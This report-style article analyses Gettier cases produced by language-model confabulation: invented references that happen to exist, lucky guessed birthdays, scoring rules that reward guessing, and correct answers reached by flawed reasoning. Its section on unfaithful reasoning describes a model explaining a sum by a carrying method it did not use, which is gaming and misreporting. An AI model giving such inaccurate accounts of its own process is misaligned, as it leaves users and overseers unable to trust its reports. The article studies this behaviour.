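# Gettier cases produced by language model confabulation

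## Gettier cases and confabulated answers

A Gettier case is a belief that is true and justified but does not count as knowledge, because it is true by luck. The name comes from the American philosopher Edmund Gettier, who described two such cases in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives a much older example from the eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara, in which thirsty travellers see a mirage, walk to the spot and find water there under a rock. They were right that there was water, but it seems wrong to say they knew it.

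Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can put their users in much the same position. When a question goes beyond what a model has learned, the model may make up an answer, which is occasionally correct. A user who believes a correct one has a true belief, and perhaps a good reason for holding it. Whether the user knows the answer, and what is missing if not, depends on what one thinks went wrong in Gettier's original cases.

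### Justified true belief and the ten coins

According to the analysis that Gettier attacked, a person S knows a proposition P exactly when P is true, S believes P, and S is justified in believing P. Truth is required because nobody can know something false. People who felt certain in 2016 that Hillary Clinton would win the election did not know it. Belief here means being close to sure, not just having a hunch. Justification is required to rule out lucky guesses. Someone who flips a coin and feels confident, for no reason, that it will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does.

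Gettier's paper is about 930 words long, by the count in Turri's *In Gettier's wake*, and its argument needs only two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that a person who is justified in believing P, deduces Q from P, and accepts Q because of that deduction is also justified in believing Q.

Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. He correctly deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, so he is justified in believing that too. But Smith himself will get the job and, without knowing it, he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is a justified true belief,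 but it is not knowledge, because his own coins make it true and all his evidence was about Jones's.

### Zagzebski's recipe

Many philosophers tried to repair the definition by setting stricter requirements for justification or by adding a fourth condition. Zagzebski (1994) argued in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* that such repairs will keep failing, and gave a recipe for counterexamples. The recipe starts with a belief that is justified strongly enough for knowledge but is false because of bad luck, then adds a second stroke of luck, unconnected with the justification, that makes the belief true.

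One of her examples involves no trickery or faulty reasoning. Mary looks into a dim living room from fifteen feet away, sees a man in her husband's usual chair and believes that her husband is in the living room. She has made this identification many times and is almost always right. This time the man is her husband's brother, who she has strong reason to think is in Australia. Her belief is justified but false. If her husband is also in the room, on the other side where she cannot see him, her belief is true, but she still does not know that he is there. Her eyesight, attention and evidence are the same in both versions.

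The recipe is general because it doesn't depend on what justification consists of. The ingredient that knowledge adds to true belief, X, might be good evidence, a process that usually yields true beliefs (the view called reliabilism), or faculties working as they should in a suitable environment. Alvin Plantinga proposed the last of these, and Zagzebski designed Mary's case to test it. If X falls even slightly short of guaranteeing truth, then some possible belief has X in full and is false. We can then keep X fixed and change some fact outside it so that the belief comes out true. The new belief has X and is true, but its truth is not due to X.

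One could close the gap between justification and truth by ruling that no false belief is ever justified. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* points out that our evidence about the world almost never entails what we believe, so on this ruling we would know next to nothing outside logic and our own minds. We could not even learn a date from an encyclopedia. Zagzebski also considers loosening the connection between justification and truth so much that beliefs true by luck count as knowledge, which she expects few philosophers to accept. The remaining option is to keep the gap and require that the believer did not reach the truth by luck. This requirement still has to specify which kind of luck rules out knowledge, because, as Pritchard (2015) remarks in *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*, defining knowledge as justified belief plus whatever excludes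 Gettier cases is not very informative.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's information about the world is stored in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training to improve its predictions of text. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, describe how a stored fact gets from the weights into an answer, following earlier work by Geva and colleagues. Given the words "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the early layers of the network build a representation of Obama that includes facts about him. The middle layers move this information to the position where the next word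 is due, and the upper layers extract the attribute needed to complete the sentence, in this case Honolulu.

A model given "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" may have no information about Johnston, but the sentence still calls for a city, and the model may well supply "Portland". No step checks that the model has information about Johnston before it produces a city, and the finished sentence is as grammatical and confident as the one about Obama. The model's probabilities may not reveal the difference either. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compared predictions for the heights of a real mountain, Mount Cook, and a made-up one, Mount Silverhorn. The model gave a confident, specific figure for both, and the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, was nearly the same (2.14 against 2.36).

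### Confabulation, true and false

The usual word for such inventions is "hallucination", and many definitions of it require falsehood. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) counts an output as a hallucination if and only if at least one claim in it is false by the standard that applies to the task. Šekrst, in *Unjustified untrue "beliefs"*, likewise describes hallucinations as false responses presented as accurate information. Such definitions are sensible for scoring a model's errors, but they make "Portland" a hallucination if Johnston was born in Seattle and not if she was born in Portland, although the model did the same thing in both cases.

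In this report, a confabulation is a specific claim, true or false, that a model produces without having recalled, retrieved or derived it. A model recalls an answer when it produces it from information about that specific fact that it took in during training. It retrieves an answer when it finds it in a document or a search result, and derives an answer when it works it out from other information.

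In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) define hallucination as fabricated text with little or no grounding in the training data, and they distinguish grounding from correctness. For example, the claim that people use only 10% of their brains is false but grounded, because many texts repeat it. In a footnote, they mention the opposite case, in which a model invents a paper title that happens to exist, and call such cases "quite rare". However, their labels would not have revealed many of these cases, because they counted a title as grounded whenever a web search for the exact title found it.

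Work on automatic summaries comes close to the same idea. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) observed that hallucinations need not be erroneous, although more than 90% of those from one system it tested were. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) called the correct ones "factual hallucinations". But this field counts a claim as a hallucination if the source document doesn't support it, so a summariser that adds a correct detail from its training data has hallucinated even though it recalled the detail accurately.

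The closest parallel is in the philosophy of human memory. In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, Bernecker (2017) argues that a confabulation can be true by luck, contrary to psychiatric definitions, which tend to treat confabulation as false memory. For example, a patient who has lost access to the facts of his own life may make up a number when a doctor asks his age, and happen to be right. For Bernecker, this is still confabulation because the apparent memory does not causally depend in the proper way on an earlier representation of the fact. *Confabulating as Unreliable Imagining* (2020) defends a rival account that also locates the fault in how the claim arose, but attributes it to an unreliable process of imagining.

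Bernecker's condition suggests a rough test for models: whether the answer would have been different if the training text had given a different birthplace. The answer about Obama presumably would have been, but the answer about Johnston would not, if the text contained nothing about her birth. This test is a little stricter than asking whether the training data contain the fact, because a fact can be in the data and play no part in the answer, just as a person can guess the name of a street they once knew but have completely forgotten.

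Recall and invention are sometimes hard to tell apart inside a model. Cheang and colleagues asked two small open models 12,293 factual questions each, then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to see how much each wrong answer depended on it. For one of the models, LLaMA-3-8B, 7,381 wrong answers depended on the name only weakly, as "Portland" would, and another 1,406 depended on it strongly. "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace is an example of the strong type, since it draws on a real association between the man and the city. It is still a confabulation on the definition above, because the model did not produce it from information about where he was born, but internally it closely resembles recall. Cheang and colleagues also counted every correct answer as recall, including any lucky guesses.

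Some recall has a traceable mechanism. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found that suppressing certain neurons makes a model lose its facts about one particular person or thing, though the effect was clear and consistent in only one of the seven models tested. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) leaves open whether any mechanical criterion can sharply separate recalling stored information from combining patterns. This matters less for Gettier cases, since "Honolulu" and "Portland" are clear enough examples of each.

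### Which knower

Whether a person who believes a model's answer knows it is a separate question from whether the model knows it. Several works address the second question. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) applies epistemological definitions of knowledge to language models. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) examines whether models meet the belief condition for knowledge, treating belief as a degree of confidence that should change with the evidence. The results were mixed. Models' confidence was high when the evidence was true, but it also fell when the evidence was merely irrelevant. Šekrst doubts that a Gettier problem can arise for models in the ordinary way, because they do not have beliefs in the conventional sense.

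We can ask whether a chatbot's user knows something without settling whether the chatbot itself has beliefs or knowledge. The user certainly has beliefs, and people can gain knowledge from things that have none, as when they learn the temperature from a thermometer. From here on, this report treats the user as the knower.

### The baseline user

The examples here all involve the same user. She has asked a model many questions over the past year, checked a good number of the answers, and nearly always found them right. Nothing about the present answer gives her reason to doubt it. She has no other evidence on the matter and believes the answer because the model gave it. Some philosophers deny that a model's word can justify her belief at all, but the examples assume for now that it can.

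A user asks a language model where Brenda Johnston was born. The model has usually given her correct answers, but it has no information about Johnston's birth and produces "Portland". The user believes it. Suppose first that Johnston was born in Seattle. The user's belief is justified by the model's track record, but through bad luck it is false. Now suppose Johnston was born in Portland. The track record and the answer are the same, so her belief is as justified as before, and it is now true. Yet she does not seem to know where Johnston was born.

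The second stroke of luck is not quite independent, because a large city is a better guess than a hamlet. But this only improves the odds without connecting this answer with this woman, and the user was not relying on it anyway. If the user had asked about Obama instead, she would have had the same kind of reason to believe "Honolulu", and most people would say that she had learned something.

Pritchard's terms help classify this luck. A belief is true by veritic luck if, formed in the same way, it could easily have been false. This luck is intervening when it comes between the basis of the belief and the fact, as when a farmer believes there is a sheep in the field because he mistakes a hairy dog for one, and a real sheep is hidden behind the dog. It is environmental when nothing goes wrong in forming the belief but something easily could have nearby, as when a driver sees a real barn in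 a district full of fake ones. Luck in getting one's evidence is harmless, as in an ordinary lucky discovery.

The user's belief about Johnston looks like a case of intervening luck, with the invented answer playing the role of the dog. It might instead be a case of environmental luck if the model had recalled Johnston's birthplace but would have made up an answer for almost anyone else in her family.

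## Invented references and guesses that turn out to be true

A reference to a scholarly paper has more parts than a one-word answer like "Portland": authors, a title, a journal, a year, and often a volume and page numbers. A model can recall some of these and make up the others, so a correct reference may be right entirely by luck, partly by luck, or not by luck at all. A date of birth is simpler, because the model usually either recalls it or guesses.

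### An invented paper that exists

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, which ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model listed a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*. The article does not exist, but the journal does, some of the named authors have published real studies, and a real paper's title starts the same way. The model appears to have combined pieces of several publications and made up the rest.

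Suppose the user asks for a source on whether RFM analysis helps shops keep their customers, and the model puts a reference together like this. In this case, four researchers with the names it gives did publish an article with that title, in that journal and year. The article was not in the model's training data, so it played no part in the answer. The user's belief that the article exists is true, and the model's track record justifies it. But if the researchers had never written the article, the model would have produced the same reference and she would have believed it just as firmly. In Zagzebski's recipe, the bad luck is that the model invented the reference, and the good luck is that the article happens to exist.

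The user probably also believes that the article supports the claim she asked about, and that belief may be false even though the article is real. If she is careful, the Gettier case will not last long, because once she has found the article in a library, she knows that it exists from having seen it.

### Real papers, wrongly described or wrongly used

Models produce most correct references by recall rather than by lucky guesses. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty topics in computer science and looked up all 100 in Google Scholar. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 were real papers with some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper. Accuracy rose with a paper's citation count, which Niimi used as a proxy for how often its details appear in the training data. At around 90 citations, the model began to shift from mixing pieces of records to recalling whole ones. Above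 about 1,250, it reproduced records almost word for word, including all twelve author names for a well-known paper on image recognition. These thresholds come from 100 references by a single model, but *GhostCite* (2026) is consistent with this pattern, since the references that recurred most often when models repeated a request were to famous papers.

The 68 real papers cited with wrong details are not Gettier cases if we take each reference as a whole, because a reference with a wrong detail is false. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) gives an example from a paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The paper cites a real work on testing the reasoning of language models, but leaves out two of its authors, adds someone who did not write it, and gives the wrong conference and year. A user who believed this reference would still be right that a paper with that title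 exists, and may well know it, since the model presumably recalled the title.

A few of Ansari's examples pair a made-up reference with a working identifier that belongs to another paper. A user who clicks the link and sees a real paper load may take this as confirmation, and she then has more reason to believe the reference even though it is still false.

The model may also give a real paper's details correctly but cite it for a claim it does not support. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) classifies this as the third of three levels of fabrication. The user can know that the paper exists, but she is mistaken about its contents. If the claim happens to be true, her belief in it may be a Gettier case, but one that has nothing to do with whether the paper exists.

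### How often models invent references

Early measurements give only a historical baseline. Naser (2026) recounts in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* that Walters and Wilder checked 636 references in 2023 and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%.

The widest recent comparison is *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, by Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it in full, with a digital object identifier (DOI) or a PubMed number. The models dated from March 2023 to May 2026 and could not search the web. The team searched four bibliographic indexes for every title. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% had a title that matched no paper. Another 30.9% had the title of a real paper and an identifier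 that led to it, 12.0% had the title of a real paper but no such identifier, and in the remaining 1.7% the model declined to answer.

Individual models' fabrication rates ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% of all responses, including refusals. A reference counted as fabricated if its title matched no indexed paper. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Ministral 3B, a very small model from the French company Mistral, had the highest rate. The combined rate for the five models released in 2026 was 35.3%.

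The range leaves out references with a real title but wrong details, which were common. Even when the title and identifier led to the same real paper, the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model had typically given the correct first author and invented the others. Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the real papers supported the passages.

They also did not categorize or count fabricated references built from real components, like Niimi's example, though they mention them in their discussion. Ansari sorted 100 fabricated references in papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025, and classed 66 as completely invented and 27 as mixtures of real and invented elements. One person did all the sorting, and the mixtures include real papers with the wrong authors as well as new titles credited to real people.

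Individual details can also be right by luck. In Niimi's data, more frequently cited papers were more likely to have the right title and first author, but no more likely to have the right year. Niimi concludes that the model rarely recalls the year and instead generates one plausible for the topic. If so, a user could know from a model that a paper exists but be right about its date only by luck. However, this analysis covered only the 68 references that contained an error. In Topaz and colleagues' data, when a model gave a real title with a matching identifier, the year was right 95.8% of the time, which is far too often for guesses. The year was right only 65.0% of the time when the identifier did not match, so lucky guesses are more likely among those references.

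Naser's audit covered ten models and 69,557 references in four fields, and found fabrication rates from 11.4% to 56.8%. Five of the models also appear in the biomedical study, often with very different rates. GPT-4o-mini invented 45.3% of its references in Naser's audit and 83.4% in the biomedical study, while Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 56.8% and 32.7% respectively. This may be partly because Naser asked for references on a topic, so a model could use famous papers, whereas Topaz and colleagues asked for a source to fit a particular passage. The rate of invention therefore depends on the request as well as the model. When Naser asked the models about the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 responses contained one.

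Web search helps but does not remove the problem. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten systems from the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 generation. Between 3% and 13% of the web addresses the systems cited did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, so they had probably never existed. The rate was higher for the two "deep research" agents as a group (10.7%), which search in many steps and write long reports, than for the eight models with ordinary search (4.8%). Newer models with a link-checking tool reduced the share of addresses that didn't work to below 1%.

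### Invented references in published papers

Many people evidently accept these references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Some references have always failed to match any known title, because of misprints or because no index lists the source. The share of unmatched references was stable until late 2022 and then rose. Zhao and colleagues estimate the number of hallucinated references from the excess over the earlier level, without deciding whether any particular reference is fabricated.

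By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for the social sciences and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these four collections alone took in 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. They were spread across many papers, with a few in each. After peer review, 85.3% of the unmatched references in a sample of bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal versions.

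Other audits also find an increase, though their figures depend on what they count. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports on an audit by Topaz and others in *The Lancet*, which found a rate of one in 2,828 for 2023 and one in 277 for the first seven weeks of 2026. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, objected that the audit used AI to tell invented references from formatting errors and didn't explain how in enough detail. For NeurIPS 2025, Ansari's data show fabricated references in about 1% of accepted papers. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, found at least two in about 5% of papers, but they also counted real papers cited with a substantially wrong list of authors.

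Some of the people who cited these works were no doubt careless and had no good reason to believe the works existed. Others, like the user with a false belief about Johnston's birthplace, probably trusted a usually reliable source that was wrong in this case. If one of the invented papers had happened to exist, the author who cited it would have been no more careful and no better informed, but nobody would have noticed anything wrong.

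### Why nobody has counted the accidental matches

None of these studies counts accidental matches, because they all treat a match as evidence that the reference is genuine. Topaz and colleagues class a reference as fabricated only if its title matches no paper. Zhao and colleagues do the same, but they also accept a title that several other papers cite, even though those papers may have copied it from one another. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check references, has a similar rule for titles. Naser gives a reference up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and accepts any reference that scores 80 or more. An invented title that happened to exist would therefore pass if the year was right, even if every author was wrong.

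Naser found that 8 of 75 references the audit had classed as hallucinated were real. But this shows only that the databases had missed them, and the model may have recalled all eight rather than guessed them.

Agrawal and colleagues call accidental matches rare but give no number. They point out that paper titles are usually too specific to turn up on the web by chance. This is more convincing for long titles than for short ones. A model in their study produced the title "Intelligent Scheduling Systems", which more than one author might have thought of. Surveys and textbooks often have titles like this.

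The identifiers in the biomedical study give a rough upper limit on how often invented titles match real papers by accident. DOIs and PubMed numbers are largely arbitrary, so a made-up identifier would almost never lead to the paper whose title the model had also made up. The 30.9% of responses in which title and identifier agreed must therefore be nearly all recalled, at least in part. Accidental title matches would have to be among the 12.0% with a real title and no matching identifier. Most of these titles are probably recalled too. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) notes that when models cite real papers, they get the title right most often and the DOI wrong most often. The rate of accidental matches is therefore probably far below 12%.

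Counting these cases would require the training data, which many developers do not publish, and even the data would not show whether a paper had influenced the answer. Researchers could instead look for matches with papers that first appeared after a model's training data ended, since the model cannot have recalled those. They could also check whether the model names the same authors when asked again, or look for internal signs of recall, as *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) does in individual neurons.

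### A guessed birthday

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Suppose the user asks the same question, the model happens to produce the right date, and she believes it. She has, if anything, better reason than usual to believe it, because she told the model to answer only if it knew. But the model had no information about the date and could as easily have produced one of the 364 wrong ones. Unlike the invented reference, this answer contains no recalled pieces that might give her partial knowledge.

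Kalai and colleagues explain why we should expect models to make such guesses. Some birthdays, such as Einstein's, appear in the training data many times, while others appear once, perhaps in an obituary, and most people's never appear. No pattern connects a person with a date, so a model cannot work out a birthday it has not seen. To estimate how often a model will face this problem, they use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the facts in a sample occur only once, the sample probably missed many others like them. The share of facts seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new.

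They derive a lower limit on errors from this. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model (one trained only to predict text) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things are true. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would not be calibrated.

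The mathematics even includes the lucky guesses. Write *s* for the share of facts seen once and *E* for the number of wrong answers to each question. Kalai and colleagues show that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most

*s* − *s*/(*E* + 1),

plus a term that shrinks as the training data grow. The model has to guess in about a fraction *s* of cases, and one guess in *E* + 1 is right. With *s* = 20% and *E* = 364, the lucky guesses make up about 0.05% of answers, or one in 1,800.

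*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argues that most publications appear several times in the training data, in catalogues, CVs and other papers' bibliographies, so statistics alone does not explain why models invent titles. It suggests that models may lack the capacity to store them all. This fits Niimi's finding that models recall a reference reliably only after many repetitions. An invented reference may therefore match a paper that was in the training data but that the model cannot reliably recall.

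### Tests that reward guessing

After its initial training, a model could learn to say "I don't know" when it has no information. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, attributes hallucinations to both next-word prediction and tests of accuracy.

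They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − 9(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 9, which is positive only if *p* is above 90%. Guessing a birthday would lose nearly nine points on average.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall, already penalises wrong guesses. On its late-2026 leaderboard, in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but came third, with 46, in the score that includes the penalty. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 54. So the most accurate model was not the best at abstaining when it would have been wrong. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong guesses among questions whose answers a model can't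 recall. Correct guesses count towards accuracy, as recalled answers do.

Abstaining reduces the proportion of guesses only if a model abstains more often when it would be guessing than when it can recall a reference. In the biomedical study, only two models declined more than 3% of requests. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never declined, and 18.5% of its responses were fabricated. Its successor, Opus 4.8, declined about half the time, yet 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated, slightly more than for the older model. It had apparently declined to give many references that it could have recalled. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways and Opus 4.8 gave only 382 responses.

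### What share of true answers are lucky

Suppose a model recalls the answer to a fraction *r* of questions and guesses on a fraction *u*, and that a fraction *g* of its guesses are right. Assume for simplicity that everything it recalls is true. Its true answers then make up *r* + *ug* of the total, and the lucky ones make up *ug*. The share of true answers that are lucky is

*ug*/(*r* + *ug*).

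The table gives this share for two hypothetical models that recall 60% and 90% of answers and guess the rest.

| Question | Chance that a guess is right | Lucky share, 40% guesses | Lucky share, 10% guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 1/2 | 25% | 5.3% |
| Four options | 1/4 | 14% | 2.7% |
| Month of birth | 1/12 | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Birthday | 1/365 | 0.2% | 0.03% |

For the first model, about one in seven true answers is a lucky guess when the question has four options, and about one in 500 when it asks for a birthday. The birthday is the clearest example of a lucky guess, but such guesses are more common when a question has few possible answers, such as whether a law has passed or which of two companies bought the other.

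A model's guesses are usually better than random. If a third of the people in a region were born in its largest city, a model that always gives that city as the birthplace will be right a third of the time. Better guesses produce more true answers that the model didn't recall, but each is less of a coincidence. If the city accounted for 95% of births, naming it would look less like a guess and more like a reasonable inference.

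A lucky answer is a Gettier case only if the user is also justified in believing it, which limits how common such cases can be. The first model gets only about 60% of birthdays right, so a user who had checked its answers would know not to rely on it. If a model answers every four-option question and is right 95% of the time, less than 2% of its true answers are lucky. A model can have a good track record and still give a high share of lucky answers only if the track record comes from different questions. This could easily happen if a user spends a year asking about well-known subjects, on which the model recalls nearly everything, and then turns to her local history, on which it mostly guesses. Her confidence carries over because the guesses sound the same as the recalled answers.

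The chance that a whole invented reference matches a real one by accident is unknown. If one invented title in a thousand happened to exist, about 0.13% of the real titles in the biomedical study would be accidental matches. At the same rate, Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025 would leave out about 150 more that happened to match real papers, because their method would have counted those as genuine.

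## Correct answers with wrong or unfaithful reasoning

A guessed birthday comes without reasoning, but models answer many other questions by first writing out steps, called a chain of thought. They will also explain almost any answer afterwards if asked. When an answer is correct, the reasoning that produced it may still contain a mistake, as when two errors cancel out. Or the stated reasoning may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not report the process that produced the answer. The distinction matters because that process may have been sound.

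### Two sums

A user asks a model for 17 × 6. The model writes that 10 × 6 = 60, that 7 × 6 = 48, and that 60 + 48 = 102. The answer is right, but 7 × 6 is 42 and 60 + 48 is 108. The first error adds six and the second subtracts six, so either one alone would have made the answer wrong. The model's track record justifies the user's belief that 17 × 6 = 102, but the belief is true only because the two errors happened to cancel. This fits Zagzebski's recipe for Gettier cases, with one error as the bad luck and the other as the good luck.

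*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an example of unfaithful reasoning. Researchers traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the total, while another worked out the last digit exactly. A total in the low nineties that ends in 5 has to be 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described carrying the one, which it had not done. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

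The model's explanation misdescribes what it did, but it didn't reach 95 by luck. The two paths together are a sensible way to add and would presumably give the right total for many other pairs of numbers. The evidence for these paths is incomplete, because the method used to find them captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and the tools may introduce some of what it shows.

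### The answer, the explanation and the process

Someone who reads a model's reasoning may believe that the answer is correct, that the steps are true and support the answer, and that the model reached the answer by those steps. Luck can affect one of these beliefs without affecting the others.

The model may instead have recalled that 17 × 6 is 102, since the product appears in many multiplication tables, and written it at the end regardless of the steps above it. The user would see the same text, but her belief in the answer would no longer be lucky. One way to tell the difference is to change the 48 to 38 and let the model continue. Its answer should change if it was adding and stay at 102 if it was recalling. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes tests of this kind that Lanham and colleagues ran on Claude models, cutting the written reasoning short or inserting mistakes. How much the answer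 depended on the reasoning varied substantially from task to task.

A model can also recall the right diagnosis for a set of symptoms but make up a reason for it that happens to be true. If the user believes both, only her belief about the reason is a Gettier case, because the model recalled the diagnosis and was right about the reason by luck.

| Case | The answer | The explanation | That the model reached the answer this way |
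|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 6, errors cancel | True by luck | False | True |
| 17 × 6, answer recalled | True, not by luck | False | False |
| 36 + 59 | True, not by luck | True | False |
| Diagnosis recalled, reason made up | True, not by luck | True by luck | False |

A user who relies only on the model's track record may hold only the first belief. A user who follows the carrying method for 36 + 59 and checks each step can know the total from her own working, however the model got it. It is harder to say whether she knows an answer that she accepts because of a false explanation, and philosophers' accounts of Gettier cases differ on this.

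### How often correct answers contain mistakes

Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) report in *EngTrace* that earlier work on competition mathematics found wrong steps behind as many as half of models' correct answers. They gave eleven newer models 2,250 engineering problems each and used a program to recheck the calculations in the responses. The share of correct answers containing a calculation whose result did not follow from its own numbers ranged from 0.6% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 23.2% for Qwen3-235B. An expert reviewed 189 of these calculations and confirmed that 171 were real errors.

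The two models are not quite comparable, because the Qwen model showed about three times as many calculations per response and so had more chances to make an error. Many of the errors may also be harmless, since the program flags even a wrongly rounded figure and Gull and colleagues allow a small tolerance in the final answer. But the program cannot detect a wrong formula. In a separate test, the program and a language model acting as judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in correct answers.

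A computer can check the whole derivation if the problems are simple enough. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) did this for grade-school mathematics, checking that each step used the right inputs and correct arithmetic, and that the last step produced the quantity the question asked for. Across three groups of problems, the share of correct answers with an invalid derivation rose from 0.5% to 7.5% to 31.6%, while the number of correct answers fell from 4,047 to 2,376. The most common error was using the wrong inputs in a step.

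These figures count every derivation with a mistake, whether or not the right answer was lucky. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) also examined how each mistake related to the answer. They collected 237 solutions to 79 very hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. In eight of these, the model made the mistake while exploring an approach or corrected it before the end. Seven mistakes concerned side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic errors too small or peripheral to change the result. The other two solutions, about 1% of those with the right answer, had no valid argument for it.

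One of the two questions concerned a violin fitted with a mute and asked, among other things, whether a particular resonance frequency went up or down. The model answered "down" because it argued that the amplitude decreases. The answer was correct, but the reason is that the mute's added mass lowers the frequency. The other question asked how many of a certain set of values in a theory with extra dimensions lie below 14. The model correctly answered three, but it wrongly concluded that the non-zero values come in identical pairs. The three values below 14 are zero and two different values, about 11.79 and 11.85.

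A user who trusted either answer would be in a Gettier case much like the 17 × 6 example. The same reasoning would have given a wrong answer if the mute had raised the frequency, or if the higher of the two values had been 14.1. The 22 other mistakes do not produce Gettier cases. A model can make a false remark in passing, or try a bad idea and drop it, and still have a good argument for its conclusion.

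The count of two is uncertain. Physicists and a panel of AI models labelled the solutions separately and agreed on whether there was a mistake only 79% of the time. The lead author settled the label for 16 of the 24. Yeadon and colleagues also did not mark a plausible claim as false just because the model gave no justification for it, so a solution that guessed a crucial step correctly could count as free of mistakes.

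### Bad reasons in medicine

Multiple-choice answers are easier to guess than the answers in the physics study, and the reasoning behind them is harder to check by computer. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on the exam that Spanish doctors take to enter specialist training. For each question, the model had to say whether each option was the one to mark and give a one-sentence clinical reason. A larger language model then compared these reasons with physicians' explanations on 108 questions.

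In 13% to 38% of their correct answers, depending on the model, the models rejected at least one wrong option for a clinically unsound reason. The models' confidence did not help identify these answers. The paper cites an older study that found flawed reasoning behind more than a third of GPT-4V's correct answers to medical image questions.

Here too, the share of lucky answers is probably smaller. A doctor with good evidence for pneumonia can be wrong about why the patient does not have asthma and still be right about pneumonia for good reasons. The grading was also strict, since it counted reasons that were merely too vague as wrong. The models were fairly small (8 to 27 billion parameters), and the results of the three Qwen and Gemma models that placed best on the exam don't show how well much larger models would do.

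The user's belief about the rejected option may matter in its own right. A medical student who reads these explanations to learn may remember the bad reason as well as the right answer, and apply that reason to the next patient.

### Cancelling the sixes

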